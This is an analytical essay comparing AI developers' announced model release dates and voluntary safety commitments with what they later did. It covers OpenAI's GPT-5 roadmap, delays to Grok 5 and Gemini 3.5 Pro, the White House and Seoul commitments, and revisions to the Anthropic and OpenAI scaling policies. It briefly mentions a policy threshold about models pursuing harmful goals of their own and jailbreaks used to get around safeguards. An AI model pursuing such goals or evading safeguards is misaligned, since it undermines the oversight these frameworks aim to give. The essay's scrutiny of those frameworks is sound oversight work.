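A developer that is raising money wants investors to expect rapid progress. Once its shares trade publicly, it also has to avoid disappointing them, which favours dates it can easily meet. Recruits may choose the company where they expect to find the most important work, so ambitious long-term goals help with hiring even if they are no guide to next year's products. The developer also needs customers to believe that a better model is close enough to be worth waiting for. It can try to convince rivals that it is too far ahead to catch, or keep quiet so that they don't speed up. Regulators are more likely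 to leave a company alone if they believe it will take precautions voluntarily.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how addressing a second audience can make a speaker more honest. A developer might like to tell investors that a very powerful model is months away and regulators that dangerous capabilities are years away, but it can't easily say both in public. A second audience can also prevent honest communication. A developer willing to tell a customer its real launch date in private may refuse to publish it because rivals would read it too.

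The critical blog techtrenches.dev pointed out that Anthropic listed a postponed training run among the risks in its prospectus, and that five weeks later its chief executive presented the delay as a safety measure in an essay. The blogger believed Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objected that no outsider had seen the original date.

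### What managers' earnings forecasts show

Earnings forecasts are useful for studying how incentives distort plans because companies later publish audited results. Rogers and Stocken collected 955 forecasts of annual earnings per share that 600 US companies issued between 1996 and 2000. On average, companies issued them about six months before the end of the financial year. Rogers and Stocken measured each error as the forecast minus the reported figure, divided by the share price.

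They also estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using measures such as disagreement among analysts and the size of analysts' past errors. When earnings are hard to predict, outsiders struggle to tell a biased forecast from an honest mistake. In those conditions, companies in financial distress issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy companies did, presumably to reassure investors. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms issued more pessimistic forecasts than those in less concentrated industries, which is consistent with trying to discourage new competitors.

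Rogers and Stocken's full model, which also included factors such as company size and recent share returns, accounted for about 27% of the variation in forecast errors. Instead of trusting or ignoring a company's statement, a forecaster could therefore do better by starting from it and correcting for the company's incentives, with a larger correction when outsiders can't easily check the statement. Investors corrected for bias in good news immediately, but they at first took bad news at face value, although it was also predictably biased.

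Rogers and Stocken also cite earlier research that found no bias when companies were raising money and the threat of lawsuits was severe. This fits the idea that legal liability makes statements more credible.

Companies can also bias their forecasts to beat them. *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (Call, Hribar and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 357 managers at US public companies. Among those whose companies issued earnings guidance, about 60% privately expected results above the midpoint of the published range, and fewer than 7% expected results below it. They wanted room for bad surprises, and 79% considered it very important to meet their latest guidance.

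Almost 90% of these managers were at least 70% confident that earnings would fall within their first published range. Past earnings at their own companies had fallen within that range only 31% of the time. Some of the misses were presumably earnings above the range, which managers had left room for, but the gap also suggests overconfidence. A sincere company with a strong reason to be accurate can still be wrong about when it will finish a model.

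Fear of lawsuits seems to affect which companies issue guidance. Among managers at companies that issued it, 9% were very concerned about shareholder lawsuits, while 47% of managers at companies that didn't said they would be if they did. If AI developers behave similarly, those with the least confidence in their dates may publish none, and the record of announced dates would make developers as a group look more reliable than they are.

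Earnings guidance is probably more accurate than AI roadmaps, because audited earnings are much easier to check than most roadmaps. Biotechnology companies may be a closer comparison, because they also depend on research whose results nobody can schedule. IESE Insight, a business school's research magazine, reports a study in which biotechnology companies' revenue forecasts were 49% too optimistic one year ahead and 305% too optimistic five years ahead. If AI roadmaps follow that pattern, forecasters should discount distant goals much more heavily than near ones.

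### What happened to climate targets for 2020

Corporate climate targets resemble AI safety commitments more than earnings forecasts do. Companies set them voluntarily, the benefits go mostly to other people, and no established institution checks the results. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Each target had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a main category of the company's emissions.

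Of these companies, 633 met their target, 88 failed, and the other 320 stopped reporting on it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes the case of the airline Finnair, whose 2020 target was missing from its financial statements in 2020. Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

The success rate depends heavily on how one counts targets with unreported outcomes. Companies met 88% of the targets whose outcomes they reported, but only 61% of all targets. Jiang and colleagues used other disclosures to work out the results for unreported targets that set an absolute level of emissions, and companies would have missed 63% of these. If the same share applied to every unreported target, the overall success rate would be about 72%.

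Companies that missed their targets faced almost no visible consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing the targets had improved companies' media sentiment and ratings. Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Shares in two of the three, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by about 6% and 4% around the coverage, so the few penalties may have fallen on companies that were honest about missing their targets.

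Even the emissions targets that companies met are weak evidence that targets change behaviour. Companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions by about as much as those that reported meeting theirs, which suggests that many would have made the same cuts without a target.

Promises should be harder to drop in frontier AI than in this setting, because there are only a handful of developers, and researchers and journalists read each new version of their safety policies. In the climate study, too, companies whose emissions got more media coverage met more targets and let fewer disappear. But an emissions target is a number with a deadline, while a developer can abandon a promise to contain "catastrophic risk" without any figure showing when it did so.

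### When announcing a plan helps to fulfil it

A published plan can also change what a company does. Once a developer names a date, managers assign staff and computing to it and customers plan around it, so missing the date does the company more harm. AI Lab Watch gives a similar reason for announcing good safety measures, saying that publicity makes a developer more likely to carry them out and can encourage other developers to do the same.

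The usual example is the semiconductor industry, whose roadmaps set out years in advance what each generation of chips would require. A new chip needs machines and materials from many suppliers, and no supplier wants to finish years before the others, so the roadmaps gave them a shared timetable. Many people in the industry credit the roadmaps with helping to sustain its pace, although nobody can observe how fast chips would have improved without them. An AI developer's roadmap coordinates fewer outside companies, so it probably mostly affects the developer's own budgets and staff.

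Announcing a launch date can create a commercial incentive to keep it, because customers plan around it. This makes announcements more accurate, which helps anyone who only wants to know the launch date. But it also makes it harder to compare plans with incentives, because when a developer keeps its date for this reason, both the announcement and the incentive predicted the launch.

Fixed dates can also lead a team to cut testing short when work runs late, and rivals learn which launch to beat. A developer that releases early to stay ahead would show negative slippage, even if its plan was sincere when published.

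## Announced dates compared with actual release dates

On 12 February 2025, Sam Altman posted a roadmap for OpenAI's next two main models, GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5. GPT-5 would combine the company's fast models with its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Asked for the release dates of "GPT 4.5 / GPT 5", Altman replied "weeks / months", according to a copy of the exchange on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025).

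On 12 February 2025, OpenAI said it would release GPT-4.5 in "weeks" and GPT-5 in "months". It released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, 15 days later, and GPT-5 on 7 August, 176 days after the announcement. GPT-4.5 was clearly on time, but GPT-5 is harder to judge because "months" sets no clear deadline.

### Turning "months" into a deadline

Altman's reply gave no date from which to measure a delay, and journalists interpreted it differently. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5 in a matter of months, GPT-4.5 within weeks* (2025) interpreted it as weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5. Nolan's *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (2025) reported that both were "weeks/months" away.

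If "months" applied only to GPT-5, the forecaster still has to choose the last day it covers.

| Longest wait that "months" allows | Deadline | GPT-5's slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 12 May 2025 | 87 days |
| Six months | 12 August 2025 | −5 days |
| Twelve months | 12 February 2026 | −189 days |

The launch was nearly three months late under a three-month limit, just in time under a six-month limit and half a year early under a twelve-month limit. A forecaster who had put 70% on OpenAI meeting the deadline would get a Brier score of 0.49 with the three-month limit and 0.09 with the six-month one. The forecaster therefore has to fix the limit before the launch, as prediction markets do by writing a deadline into the question. A twelve-month limit makes Altman almost certain to be right, but customers would have learned very little from it about whether to wait.

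With a six-month limit, the result also depends on who counts as a user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced access for free users and most subscribers on 7 August and promised it to enterprise and education customers the following week. Those customers could have received the model before or after the 12 August deadline.

On 4 April, Altman announced a change of plan: OpenAI would release the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini "probably in a couple of weeks" and GPT-5 "in a few months". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* treated this as a delay. It quoted Altman's reasons, which were that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had originally thought, that combining everything smoothly was harder than expected, and that the company wanted enough computing capacity for unprecedented demand. But a launch a few months after April could still fit the "months"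 given in the February roadmap. If OpenAI had privately been aiming for May, it delayed the launch without missing its public target.

Some of the delay probably came before OpenAI had announced a target. Nolan mentions reports from late 2024 that the company's new model was behind schedule and over budget. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended Orion, the model it released as GPT-4.5, to be GPT-5, but that Orion never improved enough across the board. If they were right, OpenAI had missed its own plan for GPT-5 before Altman posted the roadmap, and delays measured from public statements don't include that earlier miss. OpenAI also chooses which model gets which name, so it can meet or miss a target partly by relabelling.

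### What OpenAI promised to release

Altman's roadmap also described the products, and these predictions did worse than the dates.

| What Altman said in February 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 would come next and be the last model without step-by-step reasoning | It released GPT-4.5 next, but followed it in April with GPT-4.1, which also lacked such reasoning |
| OpenAI would not release o3 as a separate model | It released o3 on 16 April |
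| GPT-5 would be one system integrating much of OpenAI's technology | It released a system that automatically chose between a fast model and a reasoning model |
| Free users would get unlimited access to GPT-5 at a standard setting, barring abuse | It limited free use, then switched users to a smaller model |
| OpenAI wanted to get rid of the menu for choosing models | It made GPT-5 the default, but paying users could still select the reasoning version |

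Within days of the launch, OpenAI gave users three modes to choose from and brought back the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. OpenAI had meant to simplify the menu and did try, but it dropped the plan after customers reacted badly.

A forecaster who scored the date and the product together couldn't tell which part of a failed prediction was wrong. "GPT-5 by 12 August with unlimited free access" would have counted as a miss even though GPT-5 was released by that date. A company short of computing capacity can also keep its date by offering less of the product. This may be why OpenAI limited free users' access, since Altman had named capacity as a concern in April, though the company's launch post doesn't give a reason.

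The plan rule is less accurate for o3, because OpenAI reversed its plans twice. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will offer free ChatGPT users unlimited access to GPT-5*, Altman originally said that o3 would arrive "shortly after" o3-mini, which came out at the end of January. He cancelled the separate release in February and reinstated it in April. The plan rule would have forecast an imminent launch in January, no launch in February and an imminent launch again in April, and only the April forecast would have been right.

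The incentive rule would probably have done better in February. OpenAI had already demonstrated o3 in December and built a research tool on it, so it had already paid most of the model's development costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a competing reasoning model, R1, and Altman had responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". With GPT-5 still months away, o3 gave OpenAI something new to sell in the spring. However, Altman didn't mention competition when he changed the plan, and a simpler product range might also have had commercial value.

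### Nine dated statements

A fair comparison needs a rule for choosing statements that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The table below includes a statement if a developer or its chief executive publicly said when a named, unreleased model would come out, that time has passed, and a dated source shows whether the model had been released by then. It excludes leaked internal targets and launches without an earlier date, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google announced and released on the same day. Each revised date has its own row.

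When a statement gives a calendar period, the deadline is the last day of that period. "Shortly after" and "a couple of weeks" are read as up to four weeks, "weeks" as up to eight weeks, and "months" and "a few months" as up to six months. Any release by the deadline counts as on time. These readings are generous and were made after the event, so the tallies below also use stricter ones.

| Developer | Date of statement | Model and promised time | Deadline | Outcome | Slippage |
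|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024 | 31 December 2024 | Never released under that name | Undefined |
| OpenAI | Before February 2025 | o3 "shortly after" o3-mini | 28 February 2025 | Released 16 April 2025 | 47 days |
| OpenAI | 12 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 in "weeks" | 9 April 2025 | Released 27 February 2025 | On time |
| OpenAI | 12 February 2025 | GPT-5 in "months" | 12 August 2025 | Released 7 August 2025 | On time |
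| OpenAI | 4 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini in "a couple of weeks" | 2 May 2025 | Released 16 April 2025 | On time |
| OpenAI | 4 April 2025 | GPT-5 in "a few months" | 4 October 2025 | Released 7 August 2025 | On time |
| xAI | 7 August 2025 | Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 | At least 314 days |
| xAI | November 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 | At least 224 days |
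| Google | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro "next month" | 30 June 2026 | Unreleased on 11 August 2026 | At least 42 days |

Entries marked "at least" are minimums because the model had still not been released on the last date shown. Statisticians call these delays censored. Leaving them out would make developers look far more punctual, since the longest delay among the released models is 47 days.

The table's nine statements from four developers are a small, non-random sample. News outlets are more likely to report a famous model's delay than an ordinary model's on-time launch, so the table probably overstates how often developers are late.

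### Why the largest models were late

Anthropic planned to release Opus 3.5, the largest model of its Claude 3.5 family, in 2024. That November, Dario Amodei said only that it would come "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Anthropic's next Opus was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Opus 3.5 was either about five months late or abandoned, depending on whether Opus 4 counts as the same product under a new name.

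Amodei gave general reasons why schedules are hard to predict. The first stage of training can take months on tens of thousands of chips, and is followed by fine-tuning and by internal and external safety tests. He said the hardest problems were usually in software engineering and in making models run faster. None of this explains what happened to Opus 3.5. He also said that Anthropic's small new model, Haiku 3.5, matched the older Opus 3 while being faster and cheaper to run. A new Opus therefore had to be much better than Opus 3 to be worth its price, which could have been a commercial reason to hold it back.

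Google missed a much nearer date. In May 2026, it wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that Gemini 3.5 Pro was already in internal use and that it looked forward to releasing the model the following month. It still hadn't done so by mid-July, and Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, relayed a report that the model's coding was part of the problem. Google still launched two fast, inexpensive models and a specialised cybersecurity model on 21 July, according to Park (2026) in *Google Drops Three Gemini Models, But 3.5 Pro Is Still MIA*.

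In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Google then ranked eighth among AI laboratories on a widely used index of model performance. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had meanwhile told investors he was confident in Gemini's position. By early December, Google was releasing Gemini 4 models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*.

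Commercial incentives could explain either releasing 3.5 Pro in June or delaying it. A June release would have given customers a stronger model than Flash, but a flagship visibly worse than its rivals could have damaged Google's reputation. Under the stopping rule from the economic models, a developer has less to lose by waiting once rivals have beaten it. That fits the delay, but the rule would have been hard to use to predict the delay in May, when outsiders didn't know how good the model was.

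Elon Musk's dates for Grok 5 moved further. In August 2025, he wrote that it would be out before the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* reported that by November, when he spoke at an investment conference, the model was in training and the target was the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reported that he had not mentioned the launch since that conference, even though SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was about to list its shares. US law gives forecasts less protection in an initial public offering, so he might have kept quiet out of legal caution. He may also not have known when the model would be ready.

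xAI released smaller updates instead. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, as Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch* reported, and Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away, Grok 4.7 to follow*, gives Musk's next dates: about 7 August for Grok 4.6, with Grok 4.7 a few weeks later. On 12 September, Musk postponed 4.7 by several days. He thought that xAI had penalised long answers too heavily in training, so the model gave up too early on hard problems, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026).

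Musk also gave technical reasons for the delay to Grok 4.8. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that xAI's engineers had spent a long time cleaning training data and had rewritten much of the software for training and running models. These accounts make it plausible that technical trouble delayed Grok 5 too, but they don't explain that delay. In the same November 2026 exchange, Musk said that Grok 5 should surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", which puts the new deadline in January or February 2027. A forecaster would have to decide whether a good internal result at xAI would meet that deadline or whether the model must be publicly available.

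The publicly stated reasons for these delays are mostly technical, though Altman also mentioned computing capacity. Competition was cited only as a reason to hurry. Nobody publicly blamed a safety problem for missing any of the nine deadlines, but safety work can stop development, as it did when OpenAI paused part of its training in July 2026. Such a pause causes no measurable delay if the developer hasn't announced a release date for the model.

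### Punctuality by developer, horizon and target

OpenAI met four of its five deadlines, while Anthropic, Google and xAI together met none of their four. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more reliable, because the table's rules set generous deadlines for loose phrases such as "months" but not for calendar periods such as "June". All five of OpenAI's statements used loose phrases, while all four from the other companies named a calendar period.

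If "months" and "a few months" are read more strictly, as at most three months, GPT-5 missed both its deadlines, by 87 and 34 days, and OpenAI's record falls to two deadlines met out of five. The sample can't separate the effect of the company from the effect of its wording. The cheap-talk models would predict loose wording anyway, since a developer that loses nothing by missing a date can credibly announce only a range.

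Several rows also concern the same model, so they aren't independent. If we count only the first date for each model, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and o4-mini were on time under the generous reading, and o3, Opus 3.5, Gemini 3.5 Pro and Grok 5 were not.

How far ahead a developer announced a date explains little about whether it met that date, although one would expect a developer to know much more about a launch six weeks away than one six months away. For deadlines up to eight weeks away, OpenAI met the two it set on 12 February and 4 April. Google missed its June target by at least six weeks, even though it had set the target only six weeks ahead and its staff were already using the model. For deadlines four to six months away, OpenAI met its two generous ones for GPT-5, and Musk missed both of his for Grok 5.

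The type of model is more informative, because the delayed models were mostly the largest or most capable in their families, while the same companies kept releasing smaller ones. Anthropic released Haiku 3.5 without Opus 3.5, Google released several Flash models without 3.5 Pro, and xAI released Grok 4.5 without Grok 5. Smaller models are cheaper to train and run, and they bring in revenue while work on the flagship continues. A flagship's delay therefore makes that model less likely to arrive soon, but doesn't necessarily make the company less likely to release something.

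These delays don't look unusual for software, since nearly half of the products that Bayus and colleagues studied came out more than three months late. In the table, both Grok 5 targets were missed by more than three months. Opus 3.5 was also that late if Opus 4 counts as its replacement, and Gemini 3.5 Pro may be too. That makes three or four of the nine entries, which is too small a sample to tell whether AI developers meet their dates more or less often than other software companies.

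Release dates predicted from published plans and from commercial incentives both tend to be too early. Developers announce dates expecting their work to go well, and commercial pressure usually favours an early launch. Neither gives outsiders much warning of problems that could delay a release, such as a model being bad at coding or giving up on hard problems. An announced date for a flagship model is therefore probably a better guide to the earliest launch date than to the actual one. Evidence about the model itself, such as its results in outside tests, could improve on both kinds of prediction.

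### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written post, he described these as internal goals and said that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and that OpenAI might "totally fail".

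This was a capability target, which OpenAI could meet through internal deployment alone. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared the goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026). The announcement was 24 days early if "by September" allows the whole month, or six days late if it means before September began. Neither figure necessarily shows how early or late OpenAI met the target, because a system may have become good enough before the announcement.

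In October, Altman gave no test for "intern-level". The September post defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post doesn't mention the number of chips. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result itself. Fortune (2026) likewise said that OpenAI had succeeded by its own metrics.

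OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every working day of human labour. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures show heavy use, but agents can work for many hours without producing good research. Experiments per researcher had also risen, though OpenAI noted that its supply of computing had grown too.

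The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether its agents had completed tasks for researchers, and success generally increased between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. That is compatible with an intern working "under human direction", but not with a stricter definition that requires the system to finish alone. The October statement didn't rule out either definition.

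OpenAI's claim to have a useful research assistant is credible. The claim is much weaker evidence that OpenAI can predict its progress, because the company could decide what counts as a research assistant after seeing what its systems could do. Altman's word "plausible" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a probability of 20% or 70%.

In October 2025, OpenAI could have set a better target by specifying the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted human help, and by naming an outside judge. It could still do this for its March 2028 goal, which Fortune describes as a system that sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less supervision. Gear Live proposes watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster. Outsiders could check that more easily, but releases also depend on computing, testing and commercial choices, so an automated researcher could exist for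 months before it changed the release schedule.

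## Safety commitments compared with later conduct

OpenAI set the test for its automated research intern and judged the result itself. Companies have less control over the result when outsiders check their promises. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly documented by the end of 2024.

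### Scoring the White House commitments

The commitments were too vague to score directly. For instance, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams but did not specify what that would involve. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote criteria for each. A company got the point for empowering its safety team if it identified the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

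The researchers collected the companies' own technical reports, blog posts and product policies, using an AI search tool to help find more. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. If they had awarded points at random, at about the same rate as in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time, so the criteria left considerable room for judgement. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled the final scores.

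The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it. The paper also gives an average of 22.9% for this category, but that doesn't match its scores for individual companies. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting threats from insiders.

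The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups signed more than 15 months before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all signed in July and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37%, so signing early may matter less than being a large developer with staff to write safety documents.

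All these scores measure disclosure. Companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, so a zero can mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. That is especially plausible for weight security, because describing defences can help attackers. A point can also be weak evidence that a company met its commitment. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them had no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

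None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company ever delayed, restricted or cancelled a launch. Seven concern public reporting and three concern weight security, so a company can raise its total more by publishing a lot than by protecting its models. OpenAI's score of 83% is a reason to expect safety documents with its next model, but it is weak evidence about whether bad test results would stop the launch.

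### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that relate more directly to releases. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the results just after the 10 February 2025 deadline and found that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. This is a strict test, because a company that published a framework could still fail by leaving out one required element.

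METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later did a count using a looser test. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published safety policies by December 2025, compared with 20 that had promised to by then. Meta and xAI were among the 12, but Mistral was not. METR did not check whether companies followed their policies.

Companies that published a framework chose their own thresholds, so they can keep the Seoul promise by setting a threshold high or by raising it when a model gets close. The promise is therefore a reason to expect a delay only if the company's own policy is too.

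### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that models need once they reach certain capabilities. ASL-3, for example, mainly addresses the risk that people with modest resources and expertise could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

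Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how that exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic extended it to cases where another developer had passed, or would soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding.

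The policy's main test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its latest model posed little risk of helping people make such weapons, and so activated ASL-3. The company had to build classifiers that block dangerous requests, run them on every service that offered its models, and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked by mistake. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, says he believes the company would not have made its models this resistant to misuse without something very much like the policy. He is not neutral, but his account is good evidence that a published commitment changed the safeguards on a release.

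Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet that month. From 14 May, the standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders, whereas before it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mostly from many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That may be correct, but relaxing a requirement in the month it comes due gives forecasters less reason to trust the company's next one. A critical post from the same month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

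Smaller lapses had also led to changes. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed tests.

### The February 2026 rewrite

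In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause when it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant rivals are careful. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker requirements and adds to them if competitors do the same or it is well ahead. Usually nobody knows much about rivals' safeguards, and in that situation the old policy implied a delay but the new one doesn't.

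Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved a higher security standard, meant to stop hackers working for states from stealing models, to a list of industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic also replaced a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced a higher threshold, which applies to AI that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

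Anthropic has since adjusted that definition twice. In April it clarified that the definition refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows, for instance because other sources of progress are diminishing. Both remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold, so a forecaster who relies on them needs to check the current definition.

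The rewrite added reporting duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain in each report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it decides to proceed partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe the competition, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model above the new research threshold and leaves out important information.

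Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, its list of non-binding safety goals. By 2 April, it had met two of them by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were within the company's control, and the first required only that the projects start. The next goals for those projects are more detailed, so they should be a better test of whether the company follows through.

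### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low. A large laboratory trial didn't settle whether the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, some safeguards it had envisaged for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

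Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, potentially for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. The same problem arises whenever a company judges for itself whether the condition for a commitment has been met, and it grows as the promised response becomes more burdensome.

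### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out conditional commitments on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves AI. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model has "Critical" capability if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

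Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

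The condition about overall risk is easier to meet once one dangerous model is widely available, because a second adds less danger. The rival's release therefore both triggers the exception and helps to justify using it. OpenAI must still do better than the rival, but that is a very low standard if the rival is very careless. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. An internal safety group advises but can't block a release, while the board of directors can reverse the decision.

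Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause and noted that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Anthropic's footnote already contained a similar exception. It was broader in one respect, because it could apply when a rival was about to cross a threshold, while OpenAI's clause requires the rival to have released a model.

Like Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's therefore gives no firm forecast when a rival is careless. For example, a competitor might launch a model that helps with cyberattacks and has few safeguards, while OpenAI's own version still needs two months of safety work. The incentive rule predicts that OpenAI will launch early. The plan rule would predict that it waits if there were no exception, but the exception lets OpenAI do either and still follow its policy.

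OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least have something to look for. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company also promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier release. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Do companies keep the promises that cost least?

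If companies mainly keep the promises that burden them least, a forecaster could estimate how burdensome each promise is and trust the more burdensome ones less. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. The ratings in this table are judgements made after the results were known, so they may be biased towards the hypothesis.

| What the company had to document | Likely cost | Result |
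|---|---|---|
| Joining a forum for sharing information | Low | 16 of 16 companies |
| Reporting what its model can do | Low | 16 of 16 |
| Reporting inappropriate uses | Low | 15 of 16 |
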